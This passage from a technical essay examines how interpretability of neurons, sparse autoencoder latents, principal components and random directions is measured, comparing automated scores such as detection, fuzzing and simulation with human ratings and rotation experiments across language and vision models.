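The chance level also depends on how often the latent is active. The texts are 128 tokens long, and *SAEBench* covers dictionaries with about 20 to 1,000 latents active per token. In a dictionary of 65,000 latents with 20 active per token, an average latent would be active in about 4% of random texts if activations fell evenly across latents and tokens. Always answering "no" would then score 0.69. With 320 active per token, the latent would be active in about 47% of random texts, and always answering "no" would score only 0.38, while always answering "yes" would score 0.62. Real activations bunch together, so these percentages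 are probably too high. But some of the difference in score between sparse and dense dictionaries could come from the mix of active and inactive texts.

One remedy is to average the accuracy on active texts and the accuracy on inactive texts, which gives 0.5 to any judge who always answers the same way, as does AUC. Researchers can also measure how a judge scores without useful information by pairing each unit with a description written for a different unit. Paulo and colleagues include scores for such random descriptions in their comparison. This control measures the chance level for a particular judge, but not the baseline rate, which requires scoring arbitrary units using their own descriptions.

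### Random texts are easy to rule out

Even on a balanced test, a vague description can score almost as well as a precise one. Paulo and colleagues illustrate their prompts with a latent for the tight end, a position in American football. Suppose such a latent is active in one text out of 10,000, and 3% of all texts are about sport. The description "sport" fits every active text and about 3% of the random inactive ones. A judge who follows it therefore scores 0.985, although only one in 300 texts about sport activates the latent.

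The test can't expose this because random texts vary so much that few come close to the unit's theme. They also rarely contain the token that activates the unit, so a judge can score well without knowing whether the unit responds to that token everywhere or only in certain contexts. EleutherAI, Paulo's research group, describes such scores as biased towards recall, the share of the unit's activating texts that the description covers. The scores are a weak check on precision, the share of texts fitting the description that activate the unit.

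If the inactive texts are all about other football positions, a judge who follows the description "sport" answers "yes" to everything and scores 0.5, while a judge who follows "tight end" still scores close to 1. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking such inactive texts from the active texts of latents with similar decoder directions. They cite work in which many existing descriptions could not be used to distinguish similar latents.

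Harder tests lower scores and make them less comparable, because the result depends on how similar the inactive texts are to the active ones. Two latents may also be near-duplicates that no description could tell apart. A random direction has no decoder neighbours, so a fair baseline needs a rule for choosing inactive texts that works for every kind of unit. One option is to pick the inactive texts that an embedding model rates as most similar to the active ones.

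### Intruder detection without a description

A unit can score low on any of these tests because its description is poor, even if the unit itself is interpretable. Paulo and Belrose (2026) avoid this problem in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* by not using descriptions. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell active examples from inactive ones, even if no short phrase captures the difference.

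Each trial has five texts of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent and come from the same tenth of its activation range. The fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. Marks show where the latent is active in the four texts, and about as many tokens are marked at random in the intruder.

The two researchers did the task for 105 latents from sparse autoencoders trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the active texts came from the top tenth of activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. For most of these latents, therefore, the active texts have something recognisable in common across the activation range, though it is clearer at the top. Most latents had only 10 to 20 trials, so the scores for single latents are rough.

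Sampling from the whole top tenth makes the test much harder to pass by luck. The top ten texts for the random direction in the previous section were almost all about cricket, so an intruder placed among four of them would be obvious. But the top tenth of a million contexts is 100,000, and only 1,000 of them are about cricket. Four texts drawn from that tenth would almost certainly have four different topics.

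The real chance level may be somewhat above 20%, however, because a judge could sometimes spot the intruder from the layout of the marks alone. Paulo and Belrose note that many latents are active on several tokens in a text, sometimes adjacent ones, whereas random marks tend to be scattered.

Another version of the test used five active texts, one of which came from a different tenth of the activation range. Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, picked out a weak example from among four of the strongest in 51% of trials. When the odd one out was a strong example among four weak ones, the model found it only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing, perhaps because the strong example looked the most typical. If most latents only detected whether one concept was present or absent, the model should have done no better than chance in either case.

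### How closely automated scores follow people's

Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with the ratings people gave 81 descriptions on a four-point scale. Paulo and Belrose compared several scores with people's accuracy at finding intruders for 105 latents.

| Automated score | Correlation with ratings of descriptions | Correlation with human intruder detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.77 |
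| Simulation | 0.60 | not tested |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | not tested |
| Embedding | 0.32 | not tested |
| Intruder detection by a language model | not tested | 0.75 |

With 81 descriptions, a correlation of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, so the ratings don't show that fuzzing is better than simulation or detection. They do suggest that all three are better than surprisal and embedding. Fuzzing agrees better with human intruder detection than detection does, which may be partly because fuzzing and the intruder task both show marked tokens.

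The results depend on the judge. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the intruders, the rank correlation with people was 0.83. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.52. Llama found the intruder only 27% of the time, and nearly every unit looks meaningless when the judge is that weak.

High correlations show that people and models rank units similarly, but not that they would call the same share of units interpretable. If a model's score were always 20 points higher than a person's, the correlation would be perfect but the baseline rate would be badly wrong. Paulo and Belrose found that people mostly scored higher than the language model, which is some evidence against the worry that models find patterns people can't see. But both studies used latents from trained sparse autoencoders, so they don't show whether models and people also agree on random directions.

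Scores also have to be repeatable. van der Ben and colleagues measured repeatability as the share of score variation that comes from lasting differences between latents. When they reworded the descriptions, this share was above 0.8 for detection and simulation on both models they studied, but below 0.3 for fuzzing. When they drew new examples from the same text collection, it was at most 0.18 for detection and around zero for simulation. The descriptions stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot, so reading them would not have revealed that the scores were unstable.

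Fuzzing agrees best with people in Paulo and Belrose's experiments but is unreliable in those of van der Ben and colleagues. Noise limits the correlation between two measurements to roughly the square root of either one's repeatability. In the latter experiments, fuzzing's repeatability on new draws was at best 0.35, which would cap its correlation with anything at about 0.59. Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.77 with people's scores, so their fuzzing scores must have been more repeatable, probably because they used more and better-chosen examples. Fuzzing seems to be a reasonable score only when the sample is large.

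### Sampling beyond the strongest inputs

Crowdsourced studies of image models have usually shown people a neuron's top images and asked whether a description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) that this measures only recall. They propose measuring the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across the whole dataset.

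Having people label all 50,000 images for one neuron and one description would cost about $600. The final version of *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) uses two techniques to cut that cost by a factor of about 40.

One is to choose informative images. Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample may contain no examples of the concept. The team used SigLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a caption, to estimate where the concept is present. They then sampled images in proportion to

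$$|\bar a_i\,\bar c_i| ,$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_i$ is SigLIP's estimate, both measured in standard deviations from their means. A fifth of the sampling was uniform, so every image had some chance of selection. To avoid bias, they gave less weight to images that this method was more likely to pick. It needed about 13 times fewer images than uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

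The other technique corrects for raters' mistakes by using Bayes' rule to combine their ratings with a prior probability from SigLIP. On images with known labels, workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk were wrong about 23% of the time. If a concept is present in 1% of images and raters err independently at this rate, only about 3% of one rater's "yes" answers are correct. Even when three raters all answer "yes", the concept is present only 27% of the time. If SigLIP gives an image a 50% chance of containing the concept, three "yes" answers raise it to 97%. The technique cut the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about three.

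The main study covered 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. To compare descriptions from five methods, three raters judged each of 180 images per neuron, at a total cost of $2,160. Linear Explanations, the method from Oikarinen and Weng's earlier paper, did best. It can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it was limited to one. Two newer methods that use language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did no better than simpler ones. The team thinks their descriptions are too specific because they focus on the images that activate a neuron most strongly.

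SigLIP helped choose and label the images and also supplied the concepts for Linear Explanations, which may have biased the comparison in that method's favour. When the team left SigLIP out of the labelling, Linear Explanations still came first on both classifiers, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect, an older method, was no longer statistically significant.

The best average correlations were only about 0.2. A high correlation over a whole dataset is hard to reach for rare concepts, as the example of 0.89 and 0.27 showed, and rater errors that remain after aggregation may lower the correlations further. These low values are good evidence that one phrase seldom captures most of a neuron's behaviour in these classifiers, but they don't mean that the phrases are unrelated to the neurons.

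### What the judge adds

An automated explainer nearly always produces a description, even when the texts share no theme. Paulo and colleagues required their model to give an interpretation on the last line and allowed it to leave out uninformative examples. Given 40 unrelated texts, a language model can comply by describing a few that happen to match, or by writing something broad enough to cover anything. Both kinds of description are as fluent as a description of a real theme.

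Testing on new texts catches many of these. For one latent, the explainer wrote that its tokens often came before or after "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity". That explanation could apply to almost any English sentence, and it scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, close to guessing. But the latent did have a theme. When the explainer saw only top examples, it described them as about food, often leftovers, and this explanation scored 0.89 on both tests. The same latent would therefore count as meaningless or clearly interpretable depending on which examples the explainer read.

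A judge can also pick out the right texts despite a poor description. Suppose the active texts are all recipes and the description is "domestic activities". A language model that sees several recipes among unrelated texts may guess that they belong together and mark them all as active. Swapping descriptions between units would show how much of a score comes from such guesses only if the wrong descriptions were equally vague. Showing the judge one text at a time prevents it from using the similarity between texts.

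Letting the explainer answer "no theme" helps, but the threshold for giving that answer differs between models and prompts, as it does between human raters. Researchers therefore have to measure the baseline rate again whenever they change the judge or the prompt.

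## How often single neurons look interpretable

Whether neurons look as interpretable as sparse autoencoder latents depends heavily on the test. The result most favourable to neurons comes from Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token's vector on its own. Without the bias terms, and without the extra gate that newer models have, such a layer computes

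$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{v}_i, \qquad a_i = \phi(\mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}),$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinearity. Each $a_i$ is the activation of one neuron, $\mathbf{k}_i$ is the direction that triggers it, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the vector it adds to the output. A sparse autoencoder has the same form, with encoder rows in place of the $\mathbf{k}_i$ and decoder columns in place of the $\mathbf{v}_i$, so the team could run the tests in *SAEBench* on the neurons directly. These neurons also come straight after a nonlinearity, which gives features some reason to line up with them.

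An ordinary neuron is active on far more tokens than a latent. To see how much this matters, the team also scored the neurons after keeping only the ten largest activations on each token and setting the rest to zero. They also tested a transcoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and used them to predict which new texts would activate each neuron or latent.

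| Unit | Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder latents | 0.790 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Neurons, ten strongest per token | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.656 |

Ye and colleagues see no substantial difference between neurons and latents, partly because they report ranges of about ±0.27 around these averages. They describe these ranges as two standard errors, but the ranges are probably the spread between individual units. If single units vary with a standard deviation of 0.137, the average of 1,000 units has a standard error of only about 0.004. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports a matching figure from running the same test five times on one sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, and calculates that two single runs must differ by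 about 0.016 before the difference is reliable.

By that standard, latents score higher than unmodified neurons in both models, and unmodified neurons score higher than neurons with random weights. The gap of 0.010 between latents and the ten strongest neurons is too small to be reliable in either model, though latents score higher in both.

Keeping the ten strongest doesn't always help. Ye and colleagues tested feed-forward layers of seven widths, from 2,048 to 20,480 neurons, in Pythia, a family of open models. Keeping the ten strongest clearly raised the score only in the narrowest layers, from 0.727 to 0.766. In the widest, the score went from 0.693 to 0.698, so wider layers did not have more interpretable neurons.

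### The same neurons by eye

One author also judged 50 units of each kind from the Gemma layer. For each unit, the author saw the ten strongest texts from 200 million tokens of web text. The order was random, and the author did not know which kind each unit was. A surface pattern might be the word "now", and a concept might be coasts or desserts.

| Unit (50 of each) | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
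|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Neurons, ten strongest per token | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder latents | 16 | 11 | 23 |

28% of the neurons and 30% of the latents looked interpretable. With samples of 50, the share for all neurons in the layer could be anywhere from about 17% to 42%, and the difference between neurons and latents has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The ratings are therefore consistent with neurons and latents being equally interpretable, or with either kind being considerably more interpretable than the other. Reliably detecting a true difference of ten points would take about 340 units of each kind. The transcoder's lead over the neurons, 27 interpretable units to 14, is harder to attribute to chance, though surface patterns account for most of it.

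All these counts depend on one person's idea of a clear pattern. In the BERT experiment, one annotator found almost three times as many patterns as another. A strict rater would lower all four counts, so the 28% is less reliable than the comparison between kinds. The ratings also didn't include random sets of texts as a control.

Imperfect blinding could have affected the comparison, because a rater who recognised the unmodified neurons could have judged them differently without meaning to. In a separate task, an annotator guessed which of the four kinds of unit each set of texts came from. The annotator was right for 86% of the unmodified neurons, against 25% expected by chance, because their activations tended to be small and to vary a lot. For the other three kinds, the annotator was right 13% to 28% of the time.

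Another set of hand ratings suggests that neurons look interpretable more often when they closely match a transcoder latent. About 6% of the neurons had an output vector whose cosine similarity with that of a latent was above 0.9, and 23 of the 50 rated from this group looked interpretable. Another 41% had no latent with a similarity above 0.3, and only 9 of the 50 rated from that group looked interpretable.

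### Why the machine scores look so much better

The neurons' average score of 0.77 suggests that GPT-4o understood most of them, yet the rater found no clear pattern in 32 of 50. Much of this conflict comes from the scale, because always answering "no" already earns a high score. Ye and colleagues say that exactly two of the 14 texts in each test are active. If so, always answering "no" would score 0.86, more than any unit in their results. With *SAEBench*'s usual four active texts, it would score 0.71, provided the random texts are all inactive. Measured from 0.71, the neurons' 0.772 is only 20% of the way to a perfect score, and the latents' 0.782 is 24% of the way. These percentages are not shares of interpretable units, but they make GPT-4o's results look much closer to the rater's.

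This conversion doesn't work for unmodified neurons, which activate at least slightly on almost every token. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the benchmark counts a text as active if the unit's activation on any token exceeds 1% of its maximum. Some random texts probably pass that threshold despite being unrelated to the neuron's theme, and the benchmark then marks the judge wrong for calling them inactive. Keeping only the ten strongest neurons removes most of these weak activations, so some of the rise from 0.710 to 0.772 may come from cleaner labels rather than clearer themes.

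The machine also had an easier task than the raters. If a neuron responds to recipes and to football reports, a description that lists both can score perfectly, but a rater looking for one clear pattern may see none.

### Balanced tests give neurons lower scores

Paulo and colleagues found a much larger gap between neurons and latents. They kept the 32 strongest neurons on each token and used equal numbers of active and inactive texts, so guessing scored 0.5. In Gemma 2 9B, the median detection score was 0.59 for neurons and 0.70 or 0.74 for latents, depending on dictionary size. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.53 for neurons and 0.79 for latents from the feed-forward layers. Descriptions assigned at random scored 0.51, so the Llama neurons were barely interpretable on this test. Keeping 256 neurons per token instead of 32 did not help.

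The choice of active texts probably explains most of the disagreement with Ye and colleagues. *SAEBench* favours strong activations, while Paulo and colleagues sample the whole range evenly. A neuron with a clear theme only in its strongest activations does well on the first test and badly on the second. But the teams also used different judges and sparse autoencoders. Measuring how much each difference matters would require running both tests on the same neurons.

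Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, also used a balanced test, on small language models they trained on children's stories. They sampled 100 neurons per model and picked active texts in proportion to activation strength. Neurons in three ordinary models, with feed-forward layers of different widths, scored 0.565, 0.605 and 0.667, each with a margin of error of about 0.05. Another model was as wide as the widest of these but could use only 8 of its 8,192 neurons per layer on any token. Its neurons scored 0.866.

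This is a much bigger gain than Ye and colleagues got by discarding weak activations after training. Limiting a model to eight neurons at a time during training can push each neuron toward a narrow role. When Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer to imitate a sparse one, each ordinary neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. They could name a concept for each of 20 randomly chosen sparse neurons, but they don't report inspecting ordinary neurons in the same way.

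The AI company Anthropic had tried a milder form of this in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), using an activation function that encourages fewer neurons to be active at once. In blind ratings, this increased the share of neurons that seemed meaningful at a quick look. Korznikov and colleagues caution that weakening a neuron's other responses can hide them without removing them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a year later, one author rated neurons and latents from a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, without knowing which were which. The median was 0 for neurons and 12 for latents. The gap is far wider than in the Gemma ratings, but the model was tiny, and the score also depended on how well a unit's effect on the output fitted its description.

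### The neurons of GPT-2 XL

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) was the first attempt to describe every neuron in a fairly large language model. GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and scored the descriptions by simulation. According to OpenAI's summary, the vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower for larger models.

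In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) calculates an average simulation score of 0.16 for a sample of 400 of these neurons. The neurons are not the only reason this score is low. Someone who knew which five texts in each test were the strongest could average 0.227 by predicting full activation throughout those five and none elsewhere. This prediction did better than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. So GPT-4 often failed to work out from the description which texts were active.

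Most descriptions did contain some information. Chen repeated the test with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, and got an average of 0.197. When Chen gave Jev descriptions of other neurons instead, the average fell to 0.017. The correct description did better than the mismatched one for 334 of the 400 neurons. A short description of a typical GPT-2 XL neuron therefore captures some of its behaviour, but not much.

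Even the highest-scoring descriptions turned out to be unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) counted roughly 1,700 descriptions with a score of at least 0.8 and audited 300 of them. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit the description, and the team put these into sentences. The neuron was active on them in 64% of cases. The team also searched a large body of text for places where the neuron was active, and the text fit the description in only 50% of them. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

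Huang and colleagues explain how a description can score above 0.8 and still be this inaccurate. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description says "2000 and 2001". The simulation test uses five texts with strong activations and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the random texts have only about a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake. The audit deliberately tests for such mistakes. Across the 300 descriptions, the simulation score had almost no relationship with accuracy in the audit (a correlation of −0.1).

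The audit may be somewhat harsh because it counts any positive activation, and descriptions based on the strongest examples tend to miss weak ones. Those descriptions are still poor accounts of when a neuron is active.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as described. On prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", they replaced one neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that single neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions.

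One reason may be that the model spreads each concept over many neurons. When the team trained a simple classifier to detect a concept from one neuron's activation, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.60 for a neuron whose description matched the concept and 0.29 for a random neuron. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 for matching neurons and 0.69 for random ones. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. A small set of neurons can therefore have a clear function, but this is weak evidence about how many of them would look meaningful individually.

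### Neurons in image classifiers

The largest human study of neurons is *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). It covers 767 units in nine image models and uses more than 130,000 responses from crowd workers. Most of the units are channels of a convolutional network, each applying one filter across the whole image. In the two-image task, participants studied nine strongly and nine weakly activating images for each unit before choosing between two new ones.

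They were right about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing, with little difference between models. They did slightly worse on the newest designs in the study, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet, a much older and smaller network. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million did not help either.

These results come from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images were among those that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the study on two models with less extreme images, taking the stronger one from around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy at the extremes did not reliably stay easy. They also checked that activations fall off smoothly towards the top, without a separate peak that might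 represent a different kind of response.

The two-image task also doesn't distinguish understanding what excites a unit from understanding what suppresses it. If the nine weak images all show blue sky, a participant can answer correctly by ruling out the new image with blue sky, without knowing what the strong images have in common.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that interpretability differs strongly between common vision models. It uses computed measures of how clear and how similar a unit's example images are, and checks them against human judgements. Vision transformers tend to score low, in line with the human study, but so do smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. Choosing between two extreme images may be too easy a task to reveal these differences.

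### Neurons and principal components

Principal components are another natural comparison for neurons. The first is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, and each later one is the direction along which they vary most at right angles to all the earlier ones. Unlike random directions, principal components depend on what the network has learned, but the method isn't designed to find sparse or meaningful units.

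There is little evidence on how often they look interpretable. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) looked for seven properties, such as the angle of an edge or the contrast between orange and blue, in the first two layers of InceptionV1. They chose the properties from an earlier catalogue of the network's neurons. Among 16 principal components, they found five of the seven in the first layer and six in the second. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions that need not be at right angles, found all seven in both layers.

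Dey and colleagues interpreted the images themselves and warn that people notice the properties they expect. They also counted how many known properties turned up among the components, not how many components made sense. Their results show that principal components can pick out some of the same properties as neurons, but they don't show which of the two looks interpretable more often.

### The rates side by side

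| Unit | Model | Judge | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer coordinates | BERT | Two annotators | Both see a pattern in at least three of the top ten sentences | 80% of 25 |
| Feed-forward neurons | Gemma-2-2B | One author | Clear pattern in the top ten texts | 28% of 50 |
| Feed-forward neurons | Gemma-2-2B | GPT-4o | Accuracy on 14 texts, mostly inactive | Mean 0.71 |
| The same, ten strongest per token | Gemma-2-2B | GPT-4o | Accuracy on 14 texts, mostly inactive | Mean 0.77 |
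| Neurons, 32 strongest per token | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 70B | Detection accuracy, half of texts active | Median 0.59 |
| Neurons, 32 strongest per token | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Detection accuracy, half of texts active | Median 0.53 |
| Feed-forward neurons | Small story models | GPT-4o-mini | Detection accuracy, half of texts active | Means 0.57 to 0.67 |
| Feed-forward neurons | One-layer transformer | One author | Rating from 0 to 14 | Median 0 |
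| All neurons | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | Simulation score of at least 0.8 | About 0.3% to 0.6% |
| Mostly channels | Nine image models | Crowd workers | Picks the more activating of two images | About 80% correct |

Averaging these results would be meaningless because they measure different things. The 80% for BERT is a share of neurons, while the 80% for image models is the share of people's answers that were correct. That second figure could mean that people fully understood 60% of the units and guessed on the rest, or that they half understood nearly all of them. The GPT-2 XL figure is the share of neurons that pass a cutoff of 0.8 on the simulation score, which is a correlation, and it would change with a different cutoff.

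Even results of the same type are hard to compare. The BERT and Gemma raters both read ten top texts per neuron, but the BERT raters accepted a pattern found in at least three of them, while the Gemma rater required a clear pattern. The models and datasets also differed, so the drop from 80% to 28% doesn't show that neurons have become less interpretable. The 28% is best compared with the 30% for latents from the same layer, because the same person judged both in the same way.

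## How often random directions look interpretable

The claim that random directions look as meaningful as neurons dates from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They ranked held-out images by the activation of a single neuron, then by their activation along a random direction. In both cases the top images seemed to have something in common. They concluded that there was "no distinction" between single high-level neurons and random combinations of them, and that the activation space as a whole represents meaning.

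This claim rested on very few images. For a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they show the top images for four neurons and four random directions, about ten digits for each. They describe one neuron as sensitive to a round stroke at the bottom of the digit and one random direction as sensitive to a round stroke at the top. They show two similar figures for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They report no counts or blind ratings, so the figures show that some random directions look meaningful but not how many do.

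MNIST also makes themes easy to find because it contains only ten kinds of image. One or two digits are likely to fill the top ten along any direction, just as one topic did in the earlier example of a random direction. The top images for one of the random directions are all 2s, and those for another are a mix of 2s and 3s. Two of the eight descriptions join alternatives with "or", which makes them easier to satisfy. Szegedy and colleagues caution that top images don't explain what a network does with the rest of its inputs.

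### Rotating a layer of AlexNet

Four years later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual impression with a count. They merged several datasets into one collection with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels a concept covers.

To test a neuron, they recorded its activation at every position in every image and found the level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They then enlarged the neuron's activation map to the size of the image and kept the region above that level. If $M$ is this region across all the images and $L_c$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, the match between them is

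$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{|M\cap L_c|}{|M\cup L_c|},$$

the area they share divided by the area that either covers. A neuron counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04. The score for a layer is the number of different concepts that its neurons detect.

How strict a threshold of 0.04 is depends on how much area the concept covers. The neuron's region covers about 0.5% of the total area. If a concept also covers 0.5%, about 8% of the neuron's region has to fall on it, compared with 0.5% by chance. If the concept covers 5%, the required share rises to 42%. A concept that covers more than 12.5% can't pass, even if the neuron's region lies entirely inside it. A neuron can therefore count as a detector for a rare concept even when most of its region falls outside that concept. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the counts but not the order in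 which networks ranked.

They applied the test to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Then they rotated the layer's activation vectors at random and repeated the test on the 256 new coordinates. Each new coordinate is the activation along a uniformly random direction, and the 256 directions are at right angles to one another. The rotation loses no information, because later layers could reverse it and produce the same output.

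After the rotation, the layer detected 80% fewer concepts. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, which move the axes only part of the way, and the layer detected fewer concepts the further they rotated it. If most directions were equally meaningful, rotating the layer would have changed which concepts it detected but not how many.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. Both networks lost many detectors, and the scene network, which had more to begin with, lost more. To check that the rotated layer was just as useful, they retrained the layers above it. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it, so a network can classify images about equally well whether or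 not its neurons correspond to concepts.

How well interpretable directions line up with individual neurons also depends on training. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each neuron's activations, significantly reduced the number of detectors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it lets a network rotate its axes more easily during training.

The 80% figure is the drop in the number of different concepts matched, not the share of random directions that failed the test. That number can fall because some directions match nothing or because several match the same concept. If 100 neurons matched 50 different concepts and 60 rotated directions matched only 10, the number of concepts would fall by 80% but the number of matching directions would fall by only 40%.

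### Why the two studies disagree

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) write that, in their experience with the image classifier GoogLeNet, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons. They give no rates, and they chose interpretable-looking random directions for their figures.

Their figures show both top images from a dataset and images that an algorithm generated from noise to activate each random direction. The generated images add evidence because clusters in a dataset can't be responsible for a theme in them. However, the algorithm needs constraints to avoid meaningless high-frequency patterns, and strong constraints can themselves make an image look meaningful.

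Much of the disagreement comes from how far down the ranking each study looked. Szegedy and colleagues looked at about ten images per direction, while Bau and colleagues used the strongest 0.5% of all positions. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the top images for the rotated direction that best detected heads looked highly consistent, but over the whole dataset that direction matched heads less well than the best neuron did.

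That can't be the whole explanation, because a random direction could pass the test of Bau and colleagues if the activations formed tight clusters. In the example of a thousand topics, the strongest 0.5% of a million contexts are 5,000 contexts, including about 950 of the 1,000 on cricket. The overlap ratio is 950/5,050, or 0.19, almost five times the threshold. Nearly every random direction in that example would count as a detector for some topic. The activations in AlexNet's layer evidently don't form such tight clusters. One likely reason is that a single position in an image can have a colour, a texture and part of an object at once, and a random direction adds up the activations of neurons that respond to different features.

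The list of concepts matters too. Szegedy and colleagues accepted any theme they could see, including "lower left loop", but Bau and colleagues accepted only concepts on their list, which misses some themes that people notice. When raters looked at the top images for the layer's original neurons, they found 194 of the 256 meaningful. They accepted the automatic label for 71% of these, and labels written by people for 91%. The list may well miss more themes for random directions, since those themes are more likely to be mixtures, such as bright windows in dark rooms, than single listed words.

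The two studies are compatible because the top images for a random direction can easily share a theme even if neurons match simple concepts more often over a wider range of activations. In the BERT experiment, Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons, which supports the 2013 observation that random directions can look interpretable too. But those neurons were coordinates of BERT's final layer, so the result is only weak evidence about neurons that come straight after a ReLU, like AlexNet's.

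### Five kinds of unit in a small language model

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, compared random directions with four alternatives in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. At each layer of the 512-dimensional residual stream, they scored 150 each of random directions, single coordinates, principal components, independent components and sparse autoencoder latents. They set negative activations of random directions and coordinates to zero, because a latent's activation can't be negative.

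They used a version of OpenAI's simulation method. GPT-4 wrote a description of each unit from five of the 20 text fragments that activated it most strongly, each 64 tokens long. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the unit's activation on each token of ten new fragments, five from among the strongest and five random.

In the early layers, latents had much higher average scores than any other kind of unit. Independent components came closest and matched the latents in layer 4. In the final layer, the latents had hardly any advantage. Single coordinates scored no better than random directions, as expected if the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary.

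Even the latents were far from fully explained. The first five in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, an average of 0.31. The highest-scoring description was mostly about the number 5, and the one with a negative score was about actions performed by a subject or object.

When Cunningham and colleagues scored the descriptions on random fragments alone, the average scores fell sharply for every kind of unit. Latents still did best, especially in early layers. But ten random fragments contain only 640 tokens, so a rarely active unit may hardly activate in them. Low scores can therefore result from too few activations to predict, as well as from poor descriptions.

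Including top fragments solves that problem but creates another. Suppose a unit has an average activation of 1 in its five top fragments and 0 in the five random ones, and that its activation varies from token to token within each fragment with a standard deviation of 0.5. A judge who predicts 1 for every token in the top fragments and 0 everywhere else gets a correlation of

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}} \approx 0.71$$

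without predicting any of the variation within a fragment.

Preliminary tests for the same project had this problem. In layer 2, single coordinates scored as well as latents on the mixed test, and better than random directions. Some coordinates stayed high throughout a fragment, for example in text full of numbers. A description such as "numeric values" was enough to tell those fragments from random ones, but not to predict which tokens within them had the highest activations. When the researchers scored the top fragments and the random fragments separately, latents did better than coordinates on both.

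Coordinates looked more interpretable than random directions in those tests, which conflicts with the later finding that the two were equally interpretable. A small difference could be real, since representations in trained models do align slightly with the models' own axes, and it could easily go undetected in comparisons of 150 units or fewer.

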